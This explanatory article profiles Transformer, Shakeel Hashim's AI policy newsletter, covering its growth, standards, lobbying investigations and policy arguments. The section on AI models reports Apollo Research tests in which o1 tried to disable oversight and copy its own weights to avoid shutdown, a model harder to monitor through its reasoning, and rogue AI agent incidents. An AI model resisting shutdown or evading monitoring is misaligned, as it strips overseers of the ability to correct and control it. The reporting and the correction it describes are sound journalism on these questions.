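# Transformer: Shakeel Hashim's AI policy newsletter and its growth into a newsroom

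## How a private weekly summary became a newsroom

Transformer is a free online publication about the politics and risks of advanced AI. Shakeel Hashim, a London journalist and former news editor at The Economist, began it as a private weekly email, opened it to the public in May 2024 and relaunched it with a staff in September 2025. Its publisher is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (Tarbell), a non-profit that also funds fellowships and grants for AI reporting at other outlets. Transformer covers transformative AI, which its team page describes as tools with unprecedented capabilities that will radically reshape society.

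Most of the public information about this growth comes from Transformer itself, much of it from job advertisements. These are fairly good evidence of things a new employee would learn in the first week, such as how many colleagues they have and who their boss is. They are much weaker evidence of how important the publication is, because they are written to attract applicants, who have no way to check such claims.

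### The private email and the public launch

Hashim had worked on both producing and marketing newsletters before he started his own. He joined the technology news site Protocol in February 2020 and worked there as a newsletter producer and as growth manager, according to *The Economist hires Hashim as a news editor* (Roush, 2022), a short item on the media trade site Talking Biz News. Earlier, he had been an analyst at Finimize, covering business and economics, and a digital journalist at News UK. After working at The Economist, he became head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members and donors prioritise reducing the risks of AI. Hashim also advised several organisations in AI safety, the work and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI, including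 loss of human control.

In Transformer's launch post, Hashim explained that for the past year he had been sending a private weekly summary to hundreds of AI professionals, including some powerful people in government, academia and non-profits. That would put the first private editions in roughly spring 2023. He went public because he had found no other AI newsletter as comprehensive and quick to read as he wanted, and because readers kept telling him that his was their favourite. The public version would be a weekly briefing for policymakers and people interested in AI policy, with an occasional news story or opinion piece, and he had four of those ready on the first day. He also disclosed his past employers and his opinions, including that governments should regulate AI.

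The May 2024 date comes from Transformer's job notice *We're hiring a policy reporter* (2025). Hashim was then a journalist-in-residence at Tarbell, a position that gives senior writers time and resources to report on AI. Tarbell, which Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, gave Hashim support that let him offer everything free. The Tarbell Center (2025) told prospective donors that his residency turned into a permanent job running Transformer. Writers usually go back to a newsroom elsewhere after a residency. Hashim now also sits on Tarbell's leadership team.

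The original product continues as the Weekly Briefing, a Friday email also titled Transformer Weekly. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), the 19 December edition, is typical. It opens with three headlines and a short signed essay on why most people had missed a year of fast progress in AI. Dozens of items follow, many only a line or two long, on online arguments, bills, lobbying, company news, job moves and research papers, and the email ends with a meme.

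### Hiring a staff

In April 2025 Hashim advertised two full-time posts. Transformer (2025) offered $100,000 to $145,000 for a managing editor, who would build a roster of freelancers, edit their work and help the publication put out pieces five days a week. It offered $65,000 to $90,000 for a reporter, who would take over writing most of the weekly newsletter that Hashim had built the publication on. He was willing to hire a reporter with no journalism experience. Both recruits would also spend a tenth of their time on Tarbell's other projects, such as mentoring its fellows or evaluating grants to other newsrooms.

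Both jobs were due to start in July, and Hashim introduced the new team in September, in a post headed "Welcome to Transformer 2.0". He said Transformer was changing from a mostly one-person, weekly newsletter to a team of reporters and editors. Jasper Jackson, who had run teams at The Guardian and the New Statesman, came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor. The reporter's post seems to have gone to Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and had written for Vox and Wired. Jamie Condliffe, who had worked at The New York Times and MIT Technology Review, took charge of a new section for outside opinion, which the April notice had suggested only as an experiment. Reported features and analysis would now appear throughout the week. To avoid flooding inboxes, Hashim promised that subscribers would by default get only two or three emails a week and could find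 the rest on the website.

Transformer next turned to Washington, advertising late in 2025 for a senior policy reporter to cover the White House, Congress, the key states and the industry's efforts to shape legislation. The salary was $90,000 to $120,000, and applications closed on 3 December. On 3 February, Roush (2026) reported in *Transformer hires Irwin as senior AI policy reporter* that the job had gone to Veronica Irwin, who had freelanced for most of the previous seven years and had covered cryptocurrency regulation for the news site Unchained.

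In its third round of hiring, Transformer looked for someone to attract readers. *We're hiring a Head of Audience* (2026) described the post as the publication's first non-editorial role, responsible for growth strategy, social media, reader analytics and paid advertising. Hashim published the notice on 9 April 2026, according to the publication's feed, Transformer (2026). The job has since gone to Oliver Kemp, previously audience editor at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, where Jackson had also worked. The current team page lists Kemp without a joining date, but the notice asked for a start in summer 2026.

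That page lists six people. Transformer's own headcounts were slightly lower, three in late 2025 and four in April 2026, which add up only if they leave out Condliffe. Without Condliffe, the newsroom now has five members, the size Tarbell had told donors it was planning for.

The bylines also suggest that the Weekly Briefing no longer depends on its founder. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026), the edition of 28 August 2026, ran without Hashim's byline. His byline returned on 16 October with *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), which covered spending by AI companies and AI safety advocates on the American midterm elections.

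Tarbell's donors backed Transformer, so it could hire in the hope that an audience would follow, whereas an ordinary newsletter business would have needed the audience first. The three editorial posts Transformer advertised in 2025 had combined salaries of between $255,000 and $355,000 a year, while subscribers paid nothing.

### Subscribers and targets

The audience grew, but far more slowly than Hashim had hoped. The first public target appeared in the April 2025 job notice, which listed marketing and growth among the managing editor's duties, "with the aim of growing our subscriber base to 40,000 within a year". Hashim did not say how many subscribers there were at the time or when the year would start. It was most likely meant to run from July 2025, when the job was due to start, to July 2026. Counting from the notice would put the deadline in April 2026, and counting from Hashim's announcement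 of Jackson's arrival would put it in September 2026.

Only two actual subscriber counts have been found. Tarbell's fundraising page, last updated on 17 September 2025, listed more than 6,000 subscribers for Transformer and repeated the goal of 40,000 or more among its plans for 2026. In April 2026, Transformer reported over 11,000 subscribers and a new goal of more than 20,000 by the end of the year.

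If the year set for reaching the first target of 40,000 subscribers ended in April, Transformer missed it by about 29,000. If the year ended in July, it had three months left to gain those 29,000, after gaining about 5,000 in the previous seven. There is no subscriber count from July or September 2026 to confirm the outcome, but Transformer almost certainly missed the target, because the April notice set a goal of only 20,000 for December. Hashim did not mention the old target in that notice, and no public explanation for the lower one has surfaced.

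Transformer fell short partly because Hashim's goal was so high: it required the September readership to grow more than sixfold. The actual rise from 6,000 to 11,000 in under seven months was an increase of more than 80%, which is quick growth for a specialist policy newsletter with a new staff.

The second target was more realistic. From mid-September to early April, Transformer added about 750 subscribers a month, and reaching 20,000 by the end of December would take a little over 1,000 a month. The year would end at around 17,500 subscribers if the monthly gain stayed the same, or around 24,000 if the percentage growth rate did, so the goal was within the range that past growth suggested. These estimates are rough because Transformer and Tarbell rounded down the counts they are based on. A full-time head of audience should have improved the odds. No subscriber count later than April has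 turned up, so it is unknown whether Transformer is close to the goal now, in December 2026.

It is also hard to tell how closely subscribers read the newsletter. Subscribing is free, and none of the job notices includes the share of subscribers who open the emails. In December 2025, the staff wrote in Transformer that readers passing the newsletter to colleagues were the "single best source" of growth. By April 2026, the publication was running paid campaigns on LinkedIn. People who subscribe through an advertisement may be less attentive than people whose boss forwarded them an edition, and the subscriber totals include both. The totals can also understate readership, because they miss everyone who reads a forwarded copy or goes straight to the website.

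Hashim wants to reach people who make decisions about AI, and no capital has 40,000 of them in its AI policy circles. The private version had only hundreds of readers, but Hashim says some were very powerful. A few dozen congressional aides who read every edition could matter more than 10,000 casual subscribers.

The evidence on this more important point is thin. Transformer stated in April 2025 that its subscribers included senior officials in the American and British governments and leaders at every major AI company. More than six months later, it used almost exactly the same sentence in a job notice for a policy reporter. The notice also listed the same eight outlets that had cited its work, in the same order, but credited the citations to its "first 18 months" instead of to less than a year. This is standard recruitment copy and may well be true, but it doesn't name or count the officials,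 and repeating it adds no evidence. The April 2026 notice refers to "a particular expansion in DC", again without a figure. Even a verified list of readers would not show whether any of them had done anything differently because of what they read.

### Looking back on itself

Transformer has published little about its own record, and what it has published usually accompanies a request. The closest it has come to a first-anniversary essay is the opening of the April 2025 job notice, where Hashim wrote that the publication had had more impact than he would ever have expected. As evidence, he pointed to its influential audience, its exclusive stories and its citations in larger outlets.

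In a similar passage in the relaunch post, Hashim called the response to his work "remarkable", with thousands of people signing up, and restated the aim of giving decision-makers the information they need to anticipate and steer the effects of transformative AI. He dated the launch to "a year ago", though it was closer to sixteen months. He did not mention the 40,000 target, which was then five months old, or anything that had gone badly.

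In a few lines in the last Weekly Briefing of 2025, the staff wrote that it had been a big year, in which a one-person newsletter had become a three-person newsroom, and asked readers to share it with a friend. They gave no subscriber figure. The holiday pieces that followed were about AI. In *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026), for instance, Hashim, Jackson and Ford forecast the fortunes of the industry and the politics around it, without reviewing their earlier forecasts. Transformer's list of posts from 18 December 2025 to mid-January 2026 contains no separate review of its own year. No year-end retrospective from December 2024 has been found either, nor any anniversary post from May or September 2026.

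The one piece with some self-criticism is a humorous list, *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025), which Ford compiled for Transformer and which was published on 26 December. One of its 13 entries is about Hashim, her editor. On 30 June 2025 he had written that the AI safety movement needed to reckon with how it "keeps losing every single major policy fight". The next day the US Senate removed a ban on AI regulation from President Trump's budget bill, and Hashim responded that the win might be less significant than it seemed. By 3 December, after another attempt to override state AI laws had failed, he was writing that the AI industry was fighting a losing battle. Ford listed the quotations in order under a heading that reversed itself twice on whether AI safety is good at politics, and jokingly invited readers to subscribe for more excellent analysis. She did not explain why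 he had misjudged the Senate vote or discuss whether his later verdict was more reliable.

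## What Transformer says it stands for and how it works

Ford could list Hashim's misjudgments because Hashim had published his opinions, as he had told readers he would. In Transformer's launch post, Hashim called the newsletter "unashamedly opinionated", like The Economist, and said he did not believe in hiding his views for the sake of "objectivity". He now has colleagues with their own views, and the publication's statement of its beliefs is more cautious.

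### Two statements of outlook

In May 2024 Hashim was writing only for himself. He called for regulation and said that AI was a very big deal and that the powerful people and companies involved needed more scrutiny. He described the briefing as focused on AI safety and admitted that his ties to the field could bias him.

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (8 September 2025) gives the collective version, which makes a much weaker claim and no longer calls for regulation. The staff believe there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing transformative AI, and some chance that the technology would pose large-scale risks. They do not claim to know how likely this is or when it might happen, but they say the odds over the coming decades are high enough to take seriously. They also promise debate, because they see deep uncertainty as the only correct response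 to the current state of AI.

The new statement is broad enough that someone who puts the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at 5%, or who thinks AI regulation is a mistake, could sign it. This suits a staff who say they do not agree on everything, but readers learn less from it about what they will find. Hashim still argues for regulation, so the 2024 post remains the better guide to the editor's views. In *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Weekly Briefing of 18 September 2026, he called President Trump's response to demands for federal AI legislation "terrible policy".

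The purpose has not changed, and both statements leave readers to make up their own minds.

The standards page has changed since the date at the top. It uses the name Coefficient Giving, which Transformer's main funder adopted only in late 2025, and gives contact details for Irwin, who joined in 2026. The statement of views probably dates from the relaunch, though, because an older version of Transformer's About page, with the funder's former name and without Irwin, has it almost word for word. The page will need another edit soon, because the staff announced in *The cyberpocalypse is here* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the edition of 23 October, that Transformer is leaving Tarbell to become an independent organisation.

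The outlook also matters in hiring. In its November 2025 notice for a policy reporter, Transformer asked for someone "sympathetic to Transformer's core mission and views", though it encouraged people to apply even if they met only some of the criteria. If that meant only the views on the standards page, it would rule out almost nobody who wants to cover advanced AI for a living. Applicants may have read more into it, since they could easily look up Hashim's opinions and he would be interviewing the finalists. In April 2026 Transformer was clearer, asking for a head of audience who takes the possibility of transformative AI seriously. That job was non-editorial, so the new wording may not mean that Hashim has changed how he chooses reporters.

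### The working rules

Most of the standards page describes for sources and readers how the staff will behave. Written rules like these show what a newsroom intends but don't prove that anyone follows them. Readers can check a few, such as whether a correction has a date and an explanation, but they can't check whether a reporter has sold some shares.

Conversations with Transformer's reporters are on the record by default, so the reporter can quote the speaker by name. The two sides can agree beforehand to talk "on background", where the reporter quotes the speaker under an agreed description such as "a former OpenAI employee". They can also agree beforehand to talk off the record, where the reporter can use the information only after getting it from someone else. Agreeing on terms first stops sources from withdrawing an embarrassing remark after making it. The staff also promise never to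 describe a press officer as "a source familiar", because that would let a company pass off its own message as a leak.

Some officials and companies will give interviews only if they can approve their quotes before publication. Transformer refuses this for on-the-record conversations. Its reporters don't send drafts to the people they quote, and if they check a technical detail with a source, they consider only factual changes. However, a source can speak off the record and then discuss with the reporter which quotes can go on the record. An official could use this to get much of what quote approval offers, including the chance to leave out awkward remarks.

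Transformer's staff promise a right of reply, which means putting claims to any person or company they criticise before publishing, and reflecting the response fairly where it is relevant. The rule has no exception for commentary, so read literally it covers the essays in the Weekly Briefing. Hashim's September essay on Trump quotes the president's post but mentions no request for comment. Hashim may have asked and heard nothing, so this does not prove a breach. Columnists rarely seek comment before criticising a politician's public statements, so the rule is probably broader than the staff intended.

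Transformer's staff note what they corrected and when, except for very minor fixes such as typos. If they make a significant error in an email, they also correct it in a later edition.

To stop reporters from profiting from their own stories, Transformer bans staff from owning or betting on individual shares in companies they cover, and from owning AI-related funds, though they can own broader index funds. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 30 October that Anthropic, a company they write about constantly, had filed to sell shares to the public, which makes the ban more relevant. Freelancers, who write many of the longer features, are exempt, but they have to tell their editor about potential conflicts, and the editor decides whether to tell readers. Staff also refuse gifts worth more than about $50 and pay their own travel costs when they cover corporate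 events.

A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company cannot cover that company, but can cover its competitors if the article discloses the relationship. The disclosure rule applies only to romantic and financial ties, and the page gives friendship as an example of what staff will not disclose. AI safety is a small field, and Hashim used to advise many of its organisations on communications, so friendships and old working relationships seem a likelier source of bias there than marriages. But a rule on friendships would be hard to define, and reporters need friendly contacts. At least one article has disclosed more than the rule requires. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* told readers that much of it came from a forthcoming paper by its writer, Hashim and two others.

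The staff use AI tools for research, drafting and editing. They promise to give the results the same fact-checking and editing as everything else, which should catch invented facts if they do it properly. They don't promise to label articles that AI helped to draft. Transformer attributes everything it publishes to its team's "reporting and original ideas", which could be true whether a person or an AI wrote the sentences.

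### One edition of the Weekly Briefing

Hashim and colleagues opened the 18 September 2026 edition with three one-sentence news items, without comment. Security researchers had used Anthropic's model Claude to hack into OpenAI. The heads of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia would attend a state dinner for Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Anthropic said that AI now led more than a quarter of its research and development.

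An essay signed by Hashim came next, introduced with the words "But first…", which puts the editor's argument ahead of most of the news. The leaders of the major AI companies had called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, and Trump had responded by denouncing a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Hashim argued that this response would hurt Trump politically. He cited polls in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% wanted to slow development for safety even if China got ahead. He also pointed to Republicans in tight races who had broken with Trump's message, such as Senator Susan Collins.

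Hashim included the best evidence against his case, that AI ranked only 22nd among voters' most important issues. He replied that voters would demand action as AI caused job losses, cyber disasters or worse. He expressed little of the deep uncertainty that the standards page recommends when he made this forecast. He barely argued in the email for his other claim, that Trump's stance was bad policy, and instead linked to an article he had written for The Guardian that week.

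Below the essay were links to the week's longer pieces. Amit Katwala had reported on how a surge in data centre construction would affect the environment, and Julian Gewirtz argued that the United States had to regulate AI at home before it could persuade China to cooperate. These links are probably how many subscribers find the stories they don't get by email. In the first edition after the relaunch, Transformer's *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*, the link to an outside argument began with the word "Opinion". A year later the staff used verbs to distinguish reporting from opinion, writing that Katwala "dives into" a subject and Gewirtz "argues".

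The next section, "The Discourse", quoted seven people on whether to slow AI down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the whole industry to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Barack Obama doubted that voluntary standards would be enough. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought that slowing down would not do enough to limit the long-term risk. The investor David Sacks, who got the longest quotation, told the companies to slow down by themselves if they were so worried, and said that demanding regulation first would look like blackmail. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument. Readers got a forceful case against Hashim's position in the same email, in his opponents' own words. The detailed policy news came after this section.

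### Outside opinion

In June 2025 the Transformer website's menu listed only the Weekly Briefing and analysis. The relaunch added Condliffe's opinion section, which Transformer promised would be a forum for debate among experts with diverse perspectives. In its guide for contributors, Transformer asks for about 800 words with a clear argument, ideally tied to recent news and with suggestions that readers can act on. It pays a $200 fee. Company representatives can also contribute if they disclose their affiliation in the piece.

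The section opened with *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, in which Chowdhury and Kumar argued that models with excellent scores on benchmarks, the industry's standard tests, often failed in ordinary use. Their examples were GPT-5, which could not draw an accurate map of the United States, and the coding agent Devin, which got stuck in loops of errors when problems became complex. They blamed Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. Developers can choose flattering tests or train their models on the questions. Chowdhury and Kumar wanted companies to test AI within real products and with real users, before and after release.

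Rumman Chowdhury and Mala Kumar also used the piece to announce Chowdhury's new company, Humane Intelligence, which would build the infrastructure for such tests. They were therefore recommending something the company planned to provide. The article and the biographies below it made this clear, which met the disclosure rule, but the piece was still an awkward start for a forum meant for debate.

Eight other op-eds show some of the range. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposed safeguards and new standards for models that anyone can download. Transformer (2025) advertised four more on Bluesky. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness warned that AI-generated video was destroying a shared sense of reality. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggested ways to pursue AI safety policy when governments had lost interest. Abra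 Ganz and Karl Koch wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers than SB 53, a Californian AI law, seemed to offer. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought that China's plan to spread AI quickly could cause social unrest. The other three were Gewirtz's article, Vatican AI adviser Paolo Benanti's on the moral questions around superintelligence, and Alexander Blanchard's on autonomous weapons.

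The subjects and the writers' professions vary widely, but nearly all the writers want more safeguards, oversight or caution. None of the nine op-eds argues that AI regulation would do more harm than good, or that transformative AI is unlikely. Chowdhury and Kumar come closest to scepticism, but they also wanted more testing.

Nine op-eds are too few to show that Transformer never publishes arguments against AI regulation. A random sample of nine would include no such arguments about 8% of the time if one op-ed in four opposed regulation, and nearly 40% of the time if one in ten did. These nine are also not a random sample, since five date from November and December 2025. But opposition to AI regulation is common in Washington and Silicon Valley, so a forum with a full range of views should include it fairly often, and Transformer probably does not.

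Transformer's writers have disagreed with people who worry about AI, including the AI safety movement. A December 2025 article argued that researchers concerned about existential risk had lost some of academia's strengths by building a separate intellectual world. In *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Hashim criticised Amodei for making policy proposals that were too timid for the extreme danger he described.

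### The objection to a declared outlook

Transformer's guide for contributors lists four principles for choosing stories: importance, neglect by other outlets, relevance to policy and relevance to the future. Importance and neglectedness are also standard tests in effective altruism for deciding which problems to work on. To judge future relevance, editors ask what would happen if AI systems became even more powerful. This test favors stories about harms that would grow with better AI over stories about harms that would stay the same or shrink, even if the latter affect many people today.

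The site covers subjects such as copyright, jobs and the environment, but its outlook sometimes determines the angle. In November 2025 Transformer published an article on protecting children from AI, an issue with enormous public support. According to its headline, pressure on child safety "could also address frontier risks", meaning the dangers of the most advanced models.

Since the launch post, Hashim has replied that if journalists are open about their opinions, readers can judge for themselves. This works well for his essays, because a reader who knows that he favours regulation can be more sceptical when he reports that voters favour it too, and can follow his links to the polls. It would work better if the standards page were as frank as he was in 2024.

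The reply is much less convincing about how Transformer chooses stories, because readers can't take into account an article that nobody commissioned. Publishing the four principles helps, and many newsrooms publish nothing similar. But the principles are in a guide for freelancers, and a congressional aide who relies on the Friday email has little reason to open it.

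## What Transformer has reported and how its judgments have held up

Corporate lobbying over AI passes all four of those tests. Transformer's reporting on it is the easiest of its work to check because most of it relies on public records. Its coverage of AI models and its political forecasts are harder to grade. A dozen or so prominent articles cannot show how accurate the site is overall, but several made claims specific enough to check against public records or later events.

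### Following the money

Two months after Transformer's public launch, Hashim published *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, dated 15 July 2024 in the newsletter's archive. The group was the American Edge Project, a non-profit that had received $38 million from Meta. From February to June, it had spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads warning that regulating AI would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. Hashim took the spending range from Meta's Ad Library, a public database that gives ranges instead of exact sums, and the funding figure from tax records and CNBC's reporting. American Edge's chief executive sent a statement about the threat from China that did not address the figures.

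The article's facts are solid, but its headline overstates them. Meta's $38 million dated from the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. Hashim acknowledged in the text that American Edge took in another $47.5 million in 2021–22 from a source it did not have to name. "Floods" is also a strong word for less than $190,000 over five months. According to the article, 6 to 7.5 million people viewed the ads, but the library counts how often an American political ad appeared on a screen, so the number of people was probably smaller. Researchers already knew the group well. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* had described its campaign against antitrust action. Transformer's contribution was to show that the group had moved on to AI.

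By late 2025 the sums were far larger, and Transformer's main subject was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections). In December, Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traced the super PAC's links to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Zac Moffatt, the firm's co-founder, helped run the super PAC. Nathan Leamer, a former vice president at the firm, ran Build American AI, the super PAC's non-profit arm. Political consultants change jobs often, so shared employers prove little by themselves.

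Transformer's follow-up on 29 January 2026, *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, was much stronger because it traced payments. Leamer also ran the Digital First Project, which described itself as a non-profit but was not a legal entity. When Transformer asked, Leamer said it was a project within American Resolve, a non-profit that a Targeted Victory executive had set up in 2022. American Resolve's tax returns, published by ProPublica, showed payments to Targeted Victory of $200,405 in 2022 and $344,038 in 2023. That is 82% of what American Resolve spent in those two years and 52% of what it raised, so "most of its money" is accurate on either measure. The headline's present tense is less well supported, because the 2024 return did not show where the money went.

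Tax returns can't show whether Targeted Victory did useful work for its fees, and a group with no payroll has to hire outside help. The finding mattered because people in Washington had taken Digital First for a separate voice. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* includes it alongside Google and Meta. Transformer's related claim, that Targeted Victory had been central to the cryptocurrency industry's political campaign, also has outside support. Siviq's *Targeted Victory LLC*, an index of tax returns, lists about $6 million in fees from the advocacy group Stand With Crypto. In the printed reply, Leamer attacked Transformer's funders and did not dispute the payments.

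Transformer also investigated Build American AI in 2026. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) had described the group's plan to campaign for federal instead of state regulation. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reported in February that the group wanted a million "activists" by the end of May. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* then used advertising data from Google and Meta to show that the group's sign-up ads had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by the start of March. If the ads brought in all 500,000 claimed supporters, each one cost about a dollar. The data did not show how many people had signed up through the ads, and Transformer wrote only that they appeared to be the main source. Transformer also used filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign finance,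 to show that Leading the Future had given the group $500,000.

The article also criticized Public First Action, a group on the other side that funds super PACs supporting AI safety. The group presented itself as an opponent of "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

In March 2026 Transformer made its election data public in a campaign finance tracker. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the software collects new FEC filings every six hours, including the reports that groups must file within 24 hours of large election spending. It also uses each donor's employer to match individual donations with AI companies. Entries in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* link to the original filings so readers can check them. One entry shows that Think Big, which is Leading the Future's affiliate for Democratic races, reported spending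 $256,692 on 16 March against Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress.

The staff use their judgment in choosing which groups to track and what to call them. The tracker sorts spending into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", names each side would choose for itself. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) recorded the totals in late April as $8.09 million and $3.34 million, respectively. The totals don't show who gave to the non-profits behind some of the super PACs, because those non-profits do not have to name their donors.

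### AI models and a public correction

Transformer's best-documented mistake is its 5 December 2024 article, *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down*. OpenAI had just released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with test results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Hashim reported that o1 had tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of tests. In 2% of another set of tests, it had tried to copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

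The original article omitted that these figures came from tests with an extreme instruction. Apollo gave o1 a goal, such as protecting endangered species, and told it that nothing else mattered and that it must succeed "at all cost". The model then read a document saying that its developers wanted the opposite and would shut it down or retrain it if it did not comply. Given a goal without the extreme instruction, o1 tried to disable oversight in less than 1% of cases and never tried to copy itself.

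Apollo was testing whether o1 could work out that it had to preserve itself to reach its goal, not how often it would do so in ordinary use, and the headline blurred the difference.

The mistake was easy to make. Willison (2024) quoted the same two findings on his blog that day, and neither sentence mentions the instruction. Hashim also quoted a line giving the lower rate for cases without the instruction, so a very careful reader might have guessed that something was missing. After *o1 tried to avoid being shut down* (Raelifin, 2024) linked to the article on the forum LessWrong, a commenter went further and posted one of Apollo's prompts.

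Hashim corrected the article the next day. He put a notice at the top, added the missing figures beside the original ones, printed the prompts and apologised twice. He left the original text up so that readers could see what had changed, and he repeated the correction to subscribers as a "mea culpa" in that week's email from Transformer (2024). Transformer published its rules on corrections nine months later, and Hashim had already done everything they now require.

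The correction fixed the facts, but Hashim still claimed too much. He reasonably argued that people would give models similar instructions in real life, and that o1 had responded with actions those people would not want. He then concluded that an AI system told to pursue any goal "will try to avoid oversight and resist shutdown" if these get in its way. The tests were designed to create that conflict, and rates of 5% and 2% support only the claim that a model sometimes does this.

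The first version had also spread beyond his readers. RBC-Ukraine embedded Hashim's original social media post in *Unpredictable AI*, a news article headlined with the claim that ChatGPT had escaped control during testing.

There was more outside reporting on the models Transformer covered in 2026. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and its *System Card* (2026) called it the company's most capable model and described a "striking leap" in test scores. By June, Transformer's coverage focused more on who had access to the model. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a Transformer Weekly Briefing, relayed reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos for offensive hacking. It also quoted Dave Kasten, a policy commentator, who pointed out that Anthropic had released the model internally about a month before the government knew of it. Both were other people's findings,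 which Transformer attributed or marked as unconfirmed.

Ford's report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was original work. Its headline said the model "might be too powerful to understand or control". *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) summarised its findings that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and that OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned". Safety researchers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Hashim published a companion article on "neuralese", reasoning that a model does in internal numbers people cannot read.

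Fortune (2026) also found safety experts alarmed by reports of Astra's new design, which supports Ford on the central point, but their concern was narrower than her headline. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, worried that other companies might take the design further even if OpenAI did not, and he asked for an industry standard on readable reasoning. The first danger in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) was instead that Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards in response.

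### The argument over preemption

Transformer's most sustained argument about legislation concerns preemption, a national law that would override state laws on AI. AI companies want it because states such as California and New York have gone further than Congress. Transformer also broke news on the subject. On 19 November 2025 it published a draft order by President Trump that would create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Trump had signed an order by 12 December. On 11 December Transformer reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted to replace the entire text of Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, with California's weaker SB 53.

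Hashim had set out his own position that October in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. He was answering Dean Ball, who was about to become a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, and the AI policy writer Anton Leicht. By Hashim's account, they thought AI safety advocates should make a deal while they still could, accepting broad preemption in return for federal rules on advanced AI, even if they had to abandon their allies in other campaigns. He wrote that they expected that, as more people came to care about AI, worries about children and jobs would crowd out worries about the most advanced models. They also expected the industry's new super PACs to weaken the advocates further.

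Hashim called this "a terrible idea". He thought the threat from the super PACs was overstated. He doubted that Congress would pass such a deal, since a ban on state AI laws had not won even 50 Senate votes and a new attempt would probably need 60. He expected Democrats to demand exceptions, each of which would lose Republican votes. He also argued that safety advocates would be short of help in later fights if they betrayed their allies. He proposed a smaller trade, in which Congress would regulate advanced AI and override state laws on that subject only.

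In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill fairly close to that trade. It would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and make the leading developers hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risks are adequate. In exchange, for three years it would override state laws on developing AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. In Transformer, Hashim called it the best AI safety bill yet, but he worried that it might remove some protections for children and that states could no longer strengthen their own rules on advanced AI.

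Hashim was more sympathetic to Leicht this time. Leicht argued that the bill would start building the federal institutions needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a better bill would lose time. Hashim agreed that the delay could be very damaging, but did not say whether he would accept the deal. In the same edition, Ball objected to another form of federal oversight. He called Trump's new order on voluntary testing of advanced models a mistake because it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime".

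Hashim predicted that the bill would probably not advance, because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. By September his prediction looked right. When Irwin asked congressional staff whether a series of incidents with rogue AI agents would lead to action, they politely dismissed the idea. The Senate had about eight working weeks left in the year and the House six.

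Overall, Hashim was more right than Ball and Leicht about bargaining power. Safety advocates had more of it by autumn 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of those incidents. He had not foreseen this in October 2025, when he agreed with Leicht that concerns about advanced AI would probably be drowned out. His hope that a narrow deal "could actually pass" looks too optimistic, because the 2026 draft met opposition from both parties and from several AI safety groups.

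Leicht's point about time has held up better, since advocates still had no federal law on advanced AI in September 2026. Refusing a deal in 2025 set them back only if Congress would have passed it, and Hashim's count of Senate votes suggests it would not have.

### Leading the Future, from launch to trouble

Hashim had only recently formed his low opinion of the super PACs in that argument. On 26 August 2025, the day after Leading the Future's launch, Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* (2025) said that the group's $100 million would make it one of the biggest spenders in congressional elections. Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent about $135 million with its affiliates in 2024. The article said Fairshake had "shown that such spending gets results", because it had won almost all its races and probably scared other politicians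 into going easy on the industry. Seven weeks later, Hashim wrote in Transformer that the evidence that Fairshake had swung elections was weak.

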